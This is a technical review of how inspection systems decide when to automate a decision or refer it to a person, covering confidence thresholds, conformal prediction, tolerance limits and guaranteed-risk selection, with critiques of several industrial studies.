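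| Automation rate | Images decided | Errors | Error rate among decided images | Errors as a share of all images |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 500 | 1 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 800 | 4 | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 900 | 9 | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 30 | 3.0% | 3.0% |

A factory that tolerates an error rate of 0.5% would automate the inspection of 80% of these images. A factory whose inspectors can review only 100 images would have to automate 90% and accept an error rate of 1%.

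The best point on the curve depends on how much an error costs relative to a review. Raising automation from 80% to 90% saves 100 reviews and adds 5 errors, which is worthwhile if an error costs less than 20 reviews. Going from 90% to 100% saves another 100 reviews but adds 21 errors, which is worthwhile only if an error costs less than about 5 reviews. If an error costs as much as 10 reviews, the best of the four points is 90%. The average error rate there is only 1%, but 21% of the next 100 decisions would be wrong, so a low average doesn't mean that the factory can safely automate a little more.

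The shape of the curve depends on how well the score ranks the images. A perfect score would put all 30 errors at the end of the list, so the system could automate 97% of the images without a mistake. With a useless score, the error rate would be about 3% at any threshold. Moving the threshold does not close the gap between real and ideal curves, which *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) traces to ambiguous data, limits of the model, poor ranking, limited samples and other problems.

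A stricter threshold can raise the error rate. If the one error among the first 500 images were also among the 100 most confident, cutting the automation rate from 50% to 10% would raise the error rate from 0.2% to 1%, because the same single error would be divided by fewer automated decisions. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) therefore recommends dividing errors by all items, as in the last column of the table. This rate of "silent failures" cannot rise when the threshold becomes stricter.

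Researchers often compare models by the area under the risk-coverage curve. Franc and colleagues explain that this area is a model's expected performance when the target automation rate is picked at random. But a factory runs at one operating point, and the model with the better area may perform worse there.

Counting all errors equally also works poorly for inspection, because accepting every part unchecked gives a low error rate when defects are rare. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) notes that accuracy is often a poor measure when classes are unbalanced, and that other losses can replace it. An inspection engineer could assign a cost of 5,000 to each missed defect and 50 to each sound part scrapped, or plot the rate of missed defects directly.

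Unequal costs also change which items are most worth reviewing when reviews are limited. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) sets a lower and an upper threshold and sends everything between them to a person, within a fixed review budget. If the aim is to classify as many items correctly as possible, the best items to review are those whose probability of being defective is closest to 0.5. With the costs used above, the best items are those with a probability close to 0.01, where a review saves 44.50 on average. At 0.5 a review saves only 20, because the system can scrap a doubtful part cheaply. Reviewing a part with a 0.5% chance of being defective saves the same amount.

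A factory has to weigh several of these limits at once. *Automated binary classification of hazelnut X-ray images* (2026) recommends resetting the threshold on independent production lots before use. The threshold should reflect what level of remaining defects is acceptable, how much good product the sorter must keep and how many nuts the plant can reinspect. The inspection systems below used simpler methods.

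### A limit on spread from an engineering tolerance

For a measurement, the natural starting point is the largest error the user can accept. Fakih, Wilcox and colleagues at the University of Bristol trained ensembles to estimate the mean thickness of corroded walls from ultrasonic signals (*Self- and Domain-Awareness for Machine Learning in NDE and SHM*, 2025). Their 12,415 simulated cases varied in thickness and in the roughness of the corroded surface. For walls 5 to 16 mm thick, they required an error of no more than 0.15 mm.

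The team used this tolerance to design the ensemble. They compared 16 network designs, training 250 networks of each, and chose the best performer below the size at which designs became erratic. An ensemble of 14 of these networks was enough to bring the typical error below 0.15 mm. Accuracy stopped improving at around 50 to 100 networks, and the error never fell to zero.

The check was weaker than the requirement because the team compared the 0.15 mm tolerance with a root-mean-square error, which is a kind of average. If errors are normally distributed around zero with a root-mean-square value of 0.15 mm, about a third of them fall outside the tolerance.

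In use, nobody knows the error on a new measurement, so the system needs a limit on something it can compute. Fakih and colleagues used σ, the standard deviation of the networks' predictions. They plotted σ for cases inside and outside the range of the training data and looked for a value that separated the two groups. They chose by eye to accept measurements with σ below a limit of 0.1 mm, which they judged compatible with the 0.15 mm tolerance.

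The limit on σ could have been calculated from the tolerance. The paper defines the uncertainty of a measurement as *c*σ, where *c* is a correction factor estimated from validation data. If *c*σ must stay within 0.15 mm, the limit on σ is 0.15/*c* mm, so a limit of 0.1 mm corresponds to *c* = 1.5. If errors were normally distributed with standard deviation σ, about 13% of measurements with σ at that limit would be off by more than 0.15 mm. Reducing this to 5% would require a limit of about 0.077 mm. Pyle's pipeline ensembles gave values of σ that were too small on real cracks, and if the same happened here, the limit would need to be lower still.

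Fakih and colleagues acknowledge that they have no robust way to set the limit. Their visual method needed examples from outside the training range, which they had deliberately kept back. In practice, a designer would want to train on all the available data, leaving no unfamiliar examples for choosing or checking the limit.

### A confidence limit set by hand

Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya chose the 0.90 confidence limit in their steel inspection system while developing the prototype. They wanted a cautious setting and did not search systematically for the best one. In the final test, the system referred 87.78% of images and made no errors on the other 33. This was a fair test of the limit because they had fixed it beforehand.

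Thirty-three correct decisions are fairly weak evidence of a low error rate. A system with a true error rate of 5% would have an 18% chance of getting all 33 right, and one with a rate of 10% would have a 3% chance. Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya give a 95% confidence interval of 89.43% to 100% for the accuracy, so the data are compatible with one wrong decision in ten.

The 33 images also say almost nothing about whether the threshold helped. With only two mistakes among all 270 images, 33 images picked at random would have contained neither of them 77% of the time. There is better evidence in where the mistakes fell:

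| Confidence | Images | Errors |
|---|---:|---:|
| Below 0.60 | 14 | 2 |
| 0.60 to 0.90 | 223 | 0 |
| 0.90 and above | 33 | 0 |

Both mistakes were among the 14 least confident answers. If the score were unrelated to errors, the chance of that would be about 1 in 400. The score therefore probably ranks errors well, and the limit was in the wrong place. A limit of 0.60 would have automated 256 images, or 95%, without a mistake, but that figure is too optimistic as a forecast because the limit was chosen after seeing the errors.

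Costs would have been a better guide than the number of wrong labels. The system accepts scratched steel, because it treats scratches as a minor fault, and sends steel with inclusions or pitted surfaces for rework. In one of the two mistakes, it classified a scratch as an inclusion, which would have led to needless rework. In the other, it classified an inclusion as a pitted surface, but the steel would have gone for rework either way. Neither mistake would have let a bad piece through, even if the system had automated every decision.

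### A reserve output learned in training

Instead of adding a threshold to a finished classifier, developers can train the classifier to abstain. Butt, Romanelli and de Guzman (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty-Aware Defect Detection for Quality Control in Medical Device Manufacturing*, gave a network one extra output, a reserve, alongside its outputs for the classes. All the outputs add up to one. For an item whose true class is *y*, training tries to maximize

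log(*k* *q*ᵧ + *q*₀),

where *q*ᵧ is the output for the true class, *q*₀ is the reserve and *k* is a number that the developers choose.

The formula works like a bet. A gambler divides a sum of money among the classes and a reserve. The gambler gets back *k* times the amount bet on the true class, loses the amounts bet on the other classes, and keeps the reserve. Suppose *k* is 2 and there are four classes. If the gambler knows the true class, betting everything on it doubles the money. If all four classes are equally likely, spreading the money evenly returns only half of it, so keeping it all in reserve is better. In theory, the gambler should keep all the money in reserve whenever no class has a probability above 1/*k*.

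The choice of *k* therefore acts much like the cost ratio in Chow's rule. Butt and colleagues prove that *k* leads to a mixture of bets and reserves only when it is between 1 and the number of classes. The network should always abstain if *k* is below that range and never abstain if it is above.

They describe the reserve as a response to epistemic uncertainty, but the theory doesn't support that label very well. The best reserve depends on the true class probabilities, so it would stay high for an ambiguous item even if the network had unlimited training data. In their small demonstration, the network abstained mainly near the boundaries between classes, as one would expect for aleatoric uncertainty.

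The main test used 266,170 reports from a US Food and Drug Administration database of medical device problems. The reports are written descriptions of incidents, not images of parts, and the task was to classify each outcome as a malfunction, an injury, a serious injury or a death. An ordinary network classified 94.68% of the test reports correctly. With the reserve output and a target automation rate of 90%, accuracy was 97.23% on the reports the network decided, and at a rate of about 70% accuracy was nearly perfect.

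The error rate fell from 5.32% to 2.77%. The test set held a fifth of the reports, so this is roughly 1,500 fewer errors for 5,300 reviews. If the reviewers always found the right answer, the reviews would save money whenever an error cost more than about three and a half reviews.

Several features of the data limit how far this result applies to a factory. Only 0.7% of the reports concern deaths, so a system could misclassify every one of them and still reach 97% accuracy. The team labelled injuries as serious or not by searching for key phrases in the same texts the network then classified, although they removed sentences that closely matched the labels. Near-duplicate reports of one incident may also have been in both the training and the test data, which would make the task easier than in real use.

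Butt and colleagues also simulated a circuit-board soldering process with three outcomes: no defect, an open circuit or a solder bridge. Abstaining on just under 10% of cases raised accuracy from 95.10% to 98.17%. When they made the outcomes harder to distinguish, accuracy rose only from 87.59% to 89.94%. The harder test had more errors than abstentions, so even a perfect ranking of cases by uncertainty would have left an error rate of about 3%. The actual rate was 10%.

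### A pair of answers before a full review

A system can also give a person a shorter question to answer. A wafer map shows which chips on a silicon wafer have failed, and the pattern can reveal what went wrong in production. For instance, a ring of failures around the edge suggests a different cause from a scratch. Some patterns look like a mix of two types, so people can find it hard to give them a single label.

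Chu and Chung (2026), in *Morphology-Aware Ambiguity Learning for Wafer Defect Decision Support*, built a system with three possible outputs. If the classifier's confidence is at least 0.95, the system gives one answer. If confidence is lower but the two leading answers are defect types with similar shapes (a similarity score of at least 0.015), it gives an engineer both. Otherwise it flags the wafer for full review. Chu and Chung calculated similarity from 23 features of each training wafer, such as how far the failures lie from the centre and whether they form a line.

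On about 34,600 test wafers, the results were:

| | One answer | Two answers | Full review |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Share of wafers | 94.2% | 1.9% | 3.8% |
| Leading answer correct | 99.75% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| Correct answer among the leading two | – | 95.2% | 96.1% |

The automation rate was between 92% and 95% with each of seven network designs, and accuracy on the automated wafers was always above 99.7%.

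The full-review group did slightly better than the two-answer group on the last measure, but its wafers still need a full review because "no pattern" was one of their two leading answers, and 59% of them had no defect pattern. Chu and Chung only offer engineers a choice between two defects. These pairs help to identify a defect, but in doubtful cases a person has to decide whether there is one.

A comparison rule returned two answers whenever the two highest probabilities added up to at least 0.95. It sent only 1.2% of wafers for full review, but three-quarters of the pairs it returned included "no pattern".

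To estimate the benefit, Chu and Chung set the cost of a full review at 1, a choice between two answers at 0.2 and a wrong automatic answer at 10. The average cost per wafer was 0.0656, compared with 0.0810 if every uncertain wafer went for full review, a saving of 19%. This calculation adds no cost when the correct answer is missing from the pair, which happened in nearly 5% of cases. If each of those cases led to a mistake costing 10, the saving would shrink to about 8%. If choosing between two answers also cost half as much as a full review, the saving would almost disappear.

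Chu and Chung chose a confidence limit of 0.95 because a wrong diagnosis can send engineers looking for the wrong fault. They did not derive it from these costs. With a mistake ten times as expensive as a review, Chow's rule would set the limit at 0.90 for a calibrated model. Their training method deliberately lowers the classifier's confidence by giving some credit to similar defect types, so 0.95 means something different than it would for an ordinary classifier. An average of 206 wafers per test run that an ordinary classifier would have decided automatically received two answers instead. Copying a threshold from one model to another can therefore change the workload even if both models are equally accurate.

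The dataset has only one label per wafer, so the study could not test whether engineers would consider both answers in a pair reasonable. Engineers may not always need to choose between the two, since a pair can serve as a final answer when both defects call for the same action. In the steel inspection system, for example, inclusions and pitted surfaces both go for rework.

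## Setting a threshold with a statistical guarantee

A threshold that works well on labelled items may work less well on new ones, if only because the labelled items are a limited sample. Several statistical methods account for this by using a calibration set (labelled data held back from training) to choose a threshold that puts an upper limit on one kind of error in future use. The limit holds even if the model is poor, as long as new items come from the same source as the calibration items. However, a poor model usually leads to more referrals or more missed defects.

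### A limit on false calls

Suppose a factory has an anomaly detector and 150 sound parts that were not used to train it. The factory wants a threshold that no more than 10% of future sound parts will exceed. If it sets the threshold at a score that 15 of the 150 exceed, the true false-call rate would be above 10% slightly more than half the time, because the sample may be unrepresentative.

A tolerance limit adds a margin in case the calibration sample is unrepresentative by chance. Samuel Wilks worked out sample sizes for such limits in 1941, and *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (Deng, 2026) applied the limits to visual inspection. Here *S*₍ᵣ₎ is the *r*-th lowest of the *m* calibration scores, α is the highest false-call rate the factory will tolerate, and *q* is the score that exactly a share α of all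 sound parts exceed.

Nobody knows *q*, but any threshold at or above it meets the target. *S*₍ᵣ₎ is at or above *q* whenever at least *m* − *r* + 1 of the calibration scores are. Each sound part has a probability α of scoring above *q*, so the number *Z* that do so follows a binomial distribution with *m* trials and probability α. The factory therefore uses the lowest rank *r* that satisfies

P(*Z* ≥ *m* − *r* + 1) ≥ 1 − δ,

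where 1 − δ is the confidence it wants. The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, no more than a share α of future sound parts will score above *S*₍ᵣ₎.

With 150 calibration parts, a 10% target and 95% confidence, the threshold is the score at rank 142. The probability that at least nine of the 150 scores are above *q* is 96.9%, while the probability of at least ten is only about 94%. Eight calibration parts exceed the threshold, compared with the 15 that would make up 10% of the set. Over many calibration sets, the true false-call rate would average 9/151, or about 6%, which is fairly far below the 10% target.

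The highest threshold this method can give is the top calibration score. It fails only if no calibration part scores above *q*, which has a probability of (1 − α)ᵐ. For 95% confidence, this must be no more than 0.05, so

α ≥ 1 − 0.05^(1/*m*).

With 150 parts, the lowest rate the factory can claim at 95% confidence is 1.98%. It can claim a rate of 1% with only 78% confidence, and would need 299 parts to claim that rate with 95% confidence.

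| Highest false-call rate claimed, with 95% confidence | Sound parts needed | Rank of the threshold with 150 parts |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 29 | 142 |
| 5% | 59 | 148 |
| 2% | 149 | 150 |
| 1% | 299 | none |
| 0.5% | 598 | none |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | none |

If the factory collected only the minimum number of parts, the threshold would usually be higher than necessary and inspection would miss more defects. With 299 parts and a 1% target, the true false-call rate would average 0.33%. With 1,000 parts, the factory could set the threshold at the fifth-highest score instead of the highest.

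These counts assume that the parts are independent. If one worn tool made a whole batch, or if the 299 photographs show the same ten parts, the effective sample size is much smaller. In such cases, Deng recommends counting batches or specimens instead.

### A limit on escapes

The same arithmetic applies to escapes, but the calibration items must be defects. Detecting 29 out of 29 defects, as in NASA's 29-specimen demonstration, supports a detection rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence. At the same confidence, a rate of at least 99% requires detecting 299 out of 299, and 99.9% requires 2,995 out of 2,995. With one miss, the required sample grows to 46 defects for the 90% rate and 473 for the 99% rate.

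A factory can also use defects to set the threshold. If it uses the lowest score among 299 defects as the threshold, it can say with 95% confidence that no more than 1% of future defects will score below it. If the detector ranks defects badly, though, the threshold may be lower than the scores of most sound parts, and nearly everything will go to an inspector.

Defective parts are harder to collect than sound ones. A factory in which 1% of parts are defective would have to examine about 30,000 parts to find 299 defects and about 300,000 to find 2,995. It would also have to label the parts without relying on the detector, or it would never learn of the defects the detector missed. The factory with 10,000 parts described earlier had 100 defects, and two escaped. Its measured escape rate is 2%, but the 95% upper limit is about 6.2%. Even if none had escaped, the limit would be 3%.

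The problem is worse for individual types of defect. Sapoutzoglou and colleagues had at most 15 real training images of each shaver defect. Detecting all of 15 new examples would show only that the escape rate for that type is below 18%.

Engineers can make flaws deliberately or generate images of them, but tests on artificial flaws support claims only about artificial flaws. They can also fit a probability-of-detection curve, which needs fewer specimens because it assumes a particular relationship between flaw size and signal. Both approaches are reasonable, but when a supplier claims 99.9% detection based on a few dozen defects, most of the support comes from assumptions of this kind rather than from the number of defects tested. None of that support covers types of defect that nobody has seen yet.

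### False calls under control, defects missed

In August 2026, Deng tested tolerance limits on two public sets of inspection images. The first, ISP-AD, contains real production defects photographed with three optical methods, here called LSM-1, LSM-2 and ASM. For each method, Deng used 300 defect-free images to build three detectors, 150 to set the threshold and 200 to check it, and repeated this with three splits of the data. The target was a false-call rate of 10% with 95% confidence. For the second set, Magnetic Tile, Deng built two detectors from 16 defect-free images each, then used 150 more to set the threshold and 786 to check it.

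The table gives averages over the three splits. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen defective image scores higher than a randomly chosen defect-free one. Recall is the share of defective images that score above the threshold. On ISP-AD, Deng measured recall only for small point defects, but AUROC for all defect types.

| Detector and images | AUROC | False-call rate | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
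| DINOv2, LSM-2 | 0.974 | 6.8% | 70.7% |
| DINOv2, ASM | 0.942 | 5.3% | 70.7% |
| PatchCore, LSM-1 | 0.752 | 6.5% | 13.0% |
| PaDiM-style, ASM | 0.802 | 4.8% | 8.9% |
| Wide ResNet, Magnetic Tile | 0.743 | 7.3% | 37.2% |
| ViT, Magnetic Tile | 0.771 | 7.5% | 36.5% |

All nine average false-call rates on ISP-AD were between 4.8% and 6.8%, close to the 6% the theory predicts. The guarantee worked for false calls, but it did not protect against missed defects. If a factory accepted everything below the threshold, the best detector in the table would miss 29% of the point defects and the worst would miss 91%.

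The AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, so it does not show how much recall at a chosen threshold varies between splits. For DINOv2 on LSM-2 images, the AUROC changed by only about 0.006 between splits, but recall ranged from 45.5% to 87.9%. This group had only 33 point defects, so the number detected ranged from 15 to 29.

A detector may also raise an alarm on a defective image for reasons unrelated to the defect. PatchCore raised 43 alarms on the ASM images of point defects, but its highest-scoring spot touched the marked defect in only three. An inspector who looked at that spot would probably have missed the defect in the other 40.

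One of the six Magnetic Tile runs had a false-call rate of 12.3%, above the target. The guarantee permits this in about 3% of calibration sets, so one failure in six is not very surprising. The size of the excess is more surprising, because a measured rate that high should occur in fewer than 1% of runs. This might mean that the images are not fully independent. Their file names refer to groups, and the dataset's documentation does not explain whether these are separate production units.

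### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of one answer. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing it in the late 1990s. It assumes that the calibration items and the new item are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The split version, which uses a separate calibration set, has four steps:

1. Choose a score that is high when an answer fits an item badly, such as one minus the model's probability for that answer.
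2. Compute this score for the correct answer to each of *n* calibration items.
3. Sort the scores and let *q* be the one with rank (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new item, return every answer whose score is no higher than *q*.

The correct answer's score for the new item is equally likely to have any rank among the *n* + 1 scores, so it is no higher than *q* with probability at least 1 − α.

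With 99 calibration items and α at 10%, *q* is the 90th score. If *q* is 0.7, the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.3. If the model gives a part a 90% chance of being sound and an 8% chance of being cracked, the set contains only "sound", and the system can accept the part. If the chances are 55% and 40%, the set contains both answers, and the part goes to an inspector. For a measurement, the score can be the size of the error, and the set is the interval from *q* below the prediction to *q* above it.

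*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the conformal guarantee is an average over calibration sets as well as new items. For a target false-call rate of 10% with Deng's 150 sound parts, the conformal rule uses rank 136, not 142. The true rate then averages 9.9% over many calibration sets, but it exceeds 10% in about 46% of them. A factory has only one calibration set, and if that set gives a rate above 10%, the higher rate applies to every part inspected afterwards.

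An average guarantee is correspondingly cheaper. These are the minimum numbers of calibration items, which must be defects if the claim is about escapes:

| Highest error rate claimed | Average guarantee | 95% confidence |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

Anyone comparing two systems with statistical guarantees should therefore check which kind of guarantee each has. The guarantee with 95% confidence is more suitable for a safety claim about one installed system.

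### Conformal risk control

Some errors are matters of degree, as when a model outlining a crack finds most of its pixels but not all. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extended conformal prediction to losses that measure such partial errors. Let λ be a setting whose higher values make the system more cautious, for example by marking more pixels as defective, and let *B* be the largest possible loss on one item.

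1. For each value of λ, add up the losses on the *n* calibration items.
2. Add *B*, as if the next item had the worst possible loss.
3. Divide the total by *n* + 1.
4. Use the smallest λ for which the result is no more than α.

The expected loss on the next item is then at most α. If the loss is the share of defective pixels missed, *B* is 1. With 99 calibration images and an α of 10%, the losses on those images can total at most 9.

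Angelopoulos and colleagues tried this on medical images of polyps, using 1,000 images for calibration and 781 for testing. Over 1,000 random splits, the model missed an average of 9.87% of polyp pixels, against a target of 10%. The standard deviation between splits was 1.14 percentage points, so the model missed more than 10% in perhaps 45% of the splits. Some of that variation comes from the choice of test images, but again, a guarantee about the average allows individual splits to exceed the target.

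*A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) lists the method's conditions. The losses must be bounded, a more cautious setting must never increase the loss on any item, and the most cautious setting must always meet the target. The data must also be exchangeable.

The guarantee requires that more caution never increases the loss. Suppose that 1,000 settings each have a true error rate of 20%, with errors independent across settings, and that one further setting, the most cautious, has an error rate of zero. With 100 calibration items and a 10% target, each bad setting has a 0.23% chance of passing calibration by luck. The chance that at least one passes is about 90%, and the rule will then pick a bad setting. The expected error rate is therefore 18% instead of 10%. If more caution never increased the loss, this could not happen, because the settings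 would not have 1,000 separate chances to pass by luck.

Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that without that condition, the expected loss can be almost as large as the maximum. They suggest replacing the loss at each setting with the highest loss at that setting or any more cautious one. This restores the guarantee, but it's useful only if the original loss nearly satisfies the condition. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) bounds how far the expected loss can exceed the target if a user ignores the problem. With 100 candidate settings and 1,000 independent calibration items, the excess is at most 5.6 percentage points, provided the last setting meets the target on average. With 10,000 items, it is at most 1.8 points. A user can subtract this amount from the target in advance, but with 1,000 items that lowers a 10% target to 4.4% and rules out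 a 1% target.

### Selection with guaranteed risk

For referral, the natural quantity to control is the error rate among the items the system decides itself. A stricter threshold can raise this rate, so ordinary conformal risk control does not apply. Geifman and El-Yaniv had already solved this problem in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), with an algorithm called selection with guaranteed risk. The user supplies *m* labelled items, a target error rate and a permitted chance of failure δ.

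1. Sort the items by confidence, and start with a threshold in the middle of the list.
2. Count the items above the threshold and the errors among them.
3. Compute an upper limit *b* on the true error rate, using a failure probability of δ/*k*, where *k* is log₂ *m* rounded up.
4. If *b* is below the target, lower the threshold to automate more items. Otherwise raise it.
5. Repeat from step 2, halving the remaining range each time, for *k* rounds in total.

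The limit *b* is the error rate at which the binomial probability of seeing so few errors is exactly δ/*k*. The algorithm tries *k* thresholds, each of which could look good by luck, so dividing δ by *k* keeps the total chance of failure below δ.

In the invented 1,000-image example used earlier for the risk-coverage curve, if δ is 5% and there are ten rounds, each limit has a failure probability of 0.5%.

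| Automation rate | Errors among decided images | Measured error rate | Upper limit |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 1 of 500 | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| 80% | 4 of 800 | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| 90% | 9 of 900 | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| 100% | 30 of 1,000 | 3.0% | 4.7% |

A factory that tolerated an error rate of 0.5% and trusted the measured rates would automate 80% of these images. If it required a statistical guarantee, it could not automate any of them. Even with no errors, it would need more than 1,000 automated images to support a limit of 0.5%. If it could tolerate 2%, it could automate 80% with the guarantee. Cutting the automation rate from 80% to 50% hardly lowers the error limit it can guarantee, because fewer images are left as evidence.

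Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the algorithm on CIFAR-10, a collection of small everyday photographs, using about 5,000 images to set the threshold and about 5,000 others to test it. When the network classified every image, it was right 93.5% of the time. With a target error rate of 1% and a 0.1% probability that the guarantee fails, the system classified 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. If the network's confidence scores don't separate its errors from its correct answers well, the algorithm can return an error limit far above the target, so users need to check that limit.

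*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) applies similar binomial limits to language models, using a list of thresholds fixed in advance. A system can meet an error target by automating almost no decisions, so *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) adds a minimum automation rate. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) certifies the error rate and automation rate jointly.

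A third option is a guarantee that holds only on average. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) shows that a simple rule nearly meets its target on average if removing one calibration item barely changes the result. On everyday photographs, with 1,000 calibration items and a target of 90% accuracy among decided images, the rule's accuracy was slightly below 90%. The estimated correction was 0.6 percentage points. A method that meets the target with 90% confidence was safer but decided fewer images.

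### Which items the average covers

All these guarantees hold on average over some group of items, so the error rate can still be high in part of the group. If 1% of parts are defective, a system that labels every part as sound would satisfy a 99% conformal guarantee but miss every defect.

The error rate on items the system decides automatically can also be higher than the overall error rate. Suppose a conformal classifier with two classes, sound and defective, has an error rate of 10% over 1,000 parts. For 200 of them it returns both classes, which always include the correct one. All 100 errors are therefore among the 800 parts with a single answer, so the error rate on automatic decisions is 12.5%.

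Selection with guaranteed risk avoids this, but it does not directly limit escapes. If the system only accepts or refers parts, the method controls the residual defect rate. In the factory with 1% defects, a system that accepts 80% of the sound parts could let through 8% of the defects and still meet a residual defect rate limit of 0.1%.

The remedy is to calibrate on the group the claim is about, using defects for the escape rate and cracks for the escape rate of cracks. Each group then needs its own 299 examples for a 99% claim. For arbitrary continuous data, no method can guarantee useful conformal sets for every kind of item separately without further assumptions, a result that *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) credits to Vovk, Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman. A guarantee can therefore cover cracks in general, but not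 each individual crack.

### Outlining defects on steel

*Conformal Segmentation in Industrial Surface Defect Detection with Statistical Guarantees* (Shen and Liu, 2025) uses conformal risk control to detect surface defects on steel while limiting the false discovery rate, the share of marked pixels that are not defective. The system marks every pixel with a defect probability of at least 1 − λ. Shen and Liu state that this rate falls as λ rises, which is the condition the guarantee needs.

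That cannot be right in general. Raising λ lowers the probability a pixel needs, so the system marks more of them, and the extra pixels are usually the more doubtful ones. Here is an invented image with 10,000 pixels, of which 100 are defective:

| λ | Pixels marked | Defective pixels among them | Loss (false share) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 50 | 48 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 120 | 90 | 25% |
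| 0.9 | 1,000 | 99 | 90% |
| 1 | 10,000 | 100 | 99% |

Shen and Liu's formula gives an empty selection a loss of 100%. As more of the image is marked, the loss drops sharply and then climbs again. The setting that marks everything does not meet the target. In one of their two datasets, defects cover 0.18% of the average image, so marking a whole image gives a loss of about 99.8%. Neither of the theorem's conditions holds, so the theorem does not establish the guarantee.

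Their results also suggest that the loss does not fall as λ rises. If it did, a more lenient target would lead to a smaller λ and fewer marked pixels, but the average number of marked pixels rose from 75,413 to 275,284 when they relaxed the target from 70% to 90%. Their formula selects the smallest λ that meets the target, but elsewhere they describe choosing the largest, which would fit these numbers better.

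The measured false discovery rates were nevertheless below the targets in all their tests. This isn't very surprising, since a method can meet its target without a guarantee when the loss changes smoothly. Angelopoulos also notes that this loss can go up or down with the threshold, but estimates the correction for polyp images at only 0.00007. Nobody has shown that the correction is as small for steel, where defects cover much less of the image.

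Shen and Liu also controlled the share of defective pixels that the system misses. Marking more pixels can only reduce this share, so the theorem does apply. With 30% of the data used for calibration and targets of 10%, 20% and 30%, the system missed 9.1%, 19.3% and 28.3% of defective pixels.

A valid guarantee can still be of little use. With a target false discovery rate of 70%, the main network's actual rate was 67.7%, so about two-thirds of the pixels it marked as defective were sound. Controlling either rate also does not limit how many defects escape, because a system that misses 9% of defective pixels on average might outline most defects almost perfectly and miss some small ones entirely.

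### Predicting the quality of semiconductor materials

*Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing* (Gao, Perathoner and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of conformal prediction at the chemicals company Merck. The model predicts a quality measurement for a batch of a semiconductor chemical from its raw materials, before production begins. The dataset covered about 1,200 batches from five years. Because it was small, the researchers used CV+, a variant that reuses the training data for calibration instead of holding some back. They aimed for 90% of intervals to contain the true value.

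A batch is out of control if its measurement falls outside limits set three standard deviations from the process average. The model's single predictions fell outside the limits for only 1.9% of the out-of-control batches. When the team flagged every batch whose interval crossed a limit, they caught about 80% of them.

This is a big improvement, but Gao and colleagues do not report how many good batches the same rule flagged, and that number could be substantial. With frequent retraining, the intervals were about half as wide as the range between the limits, so the rule would flag almost any batch whose predicted value was outside the middle half of that range.

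Intervals with 90% coverage can catch fewer than 90% of bad batches. An interval that contains a bad batch's true value must extend beyond the control limits, so the batch is caught, but the 90% is an average over all batches and coverage can be lower for bad ones. When the team sorted the batches by their true values, coverage was above 90% in the middle of the range and below it near the upper control limit, where the model's errors were also larger. They think the most likely cause is that bad batches depend on something the factory doesn't measure. Wider intervals near that limit would restore coverage, but might be too wide to be useful.

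Gao and colleagues argue that poor coverage at the edge of the range matters less in practice, because the factory chooses raw materials whose predicted result is in the middle, where coverage is high. But they measured coverage by the true value, not the predicted one, so a batch with a prediction in the middle and a true value outside the limits counts towards the poor coverage at the edge. To support their argument, they would need to show that coverage is high among batches *predicted* to be in the middle.

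### Scanning more of a wafer when in doubt

When a classification is uncertain, the machine may be able to take another measurement instead of sending the item to a person. *Uncertainty-aware Feedback Loop Diagnosis* (Dekhovich, Smith and Soloviev, October 2026) describes a system that scans a wafer one small patch at a time. After each patch, a classifier estimates the probability that each type of defect pattern is present, and a second network chooses where to scan next.

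The system has two conformal thresholds for each type of defect, one for "present" and one for "absent". The team calibrated them separately, on wafers with and without that defect, so good results on a common defect cannot mask poor results on a rare one. When exactly one of the two answers passes its threshold, the system certifies it. Scanning stops once every defect type has a certified answer.

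The team simulated this on existing wafer maps, using 2,281 for calibration and 7,603 for testing. The system scanned an average of 61.4% of each wafer and correctly identified the full combination of defects on 97.9% of wafers. If a larger network handled the wafers that the system could not certify after a full scan, accuracy rose to 98.4%. The larger network alone, with a full scan of every wafer, reached 98.8%. Accuracy was 92.8% when a similar number of patches were chosen at random, with no stopping rule.

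In this system, raising the conformal error level α from 5% to 10% increased the scanned share of each wafer from 56.3% to 70.1% and slightly improved accuracy. A higher α makes both thresholds stricter, so in doubtful cases neither "present" nor "absent" passes, and scanning continues. α therefore controls how strict the system is and does not give the share of wafers it will get wrong.

The final rule also has no exact conformal guarantee, as Dekhovich and colleagues acknowledge. They used some of the calibration wafers to set preliminary thresholds. They then scanned the rest, using those thresholds to decide when to stop, and calculated the final thresholds from the scores at the stopping points. The guarantee applies to scans stopped by the preliminary thresholds, but the final thresholds stop the scans at different points, where the scores may differ.

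Once every part of a system is fixed, the number of errors it makes on new labelled items follows a binomial distribution, however complicated the system is. An accuracy of 97.9% on 7,603 wafers therefore gives 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 2.4%, provided that the team did not use those wafers to choose any settings and that future wafers come from the same source.

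## How distribution shift makes a threshold fail

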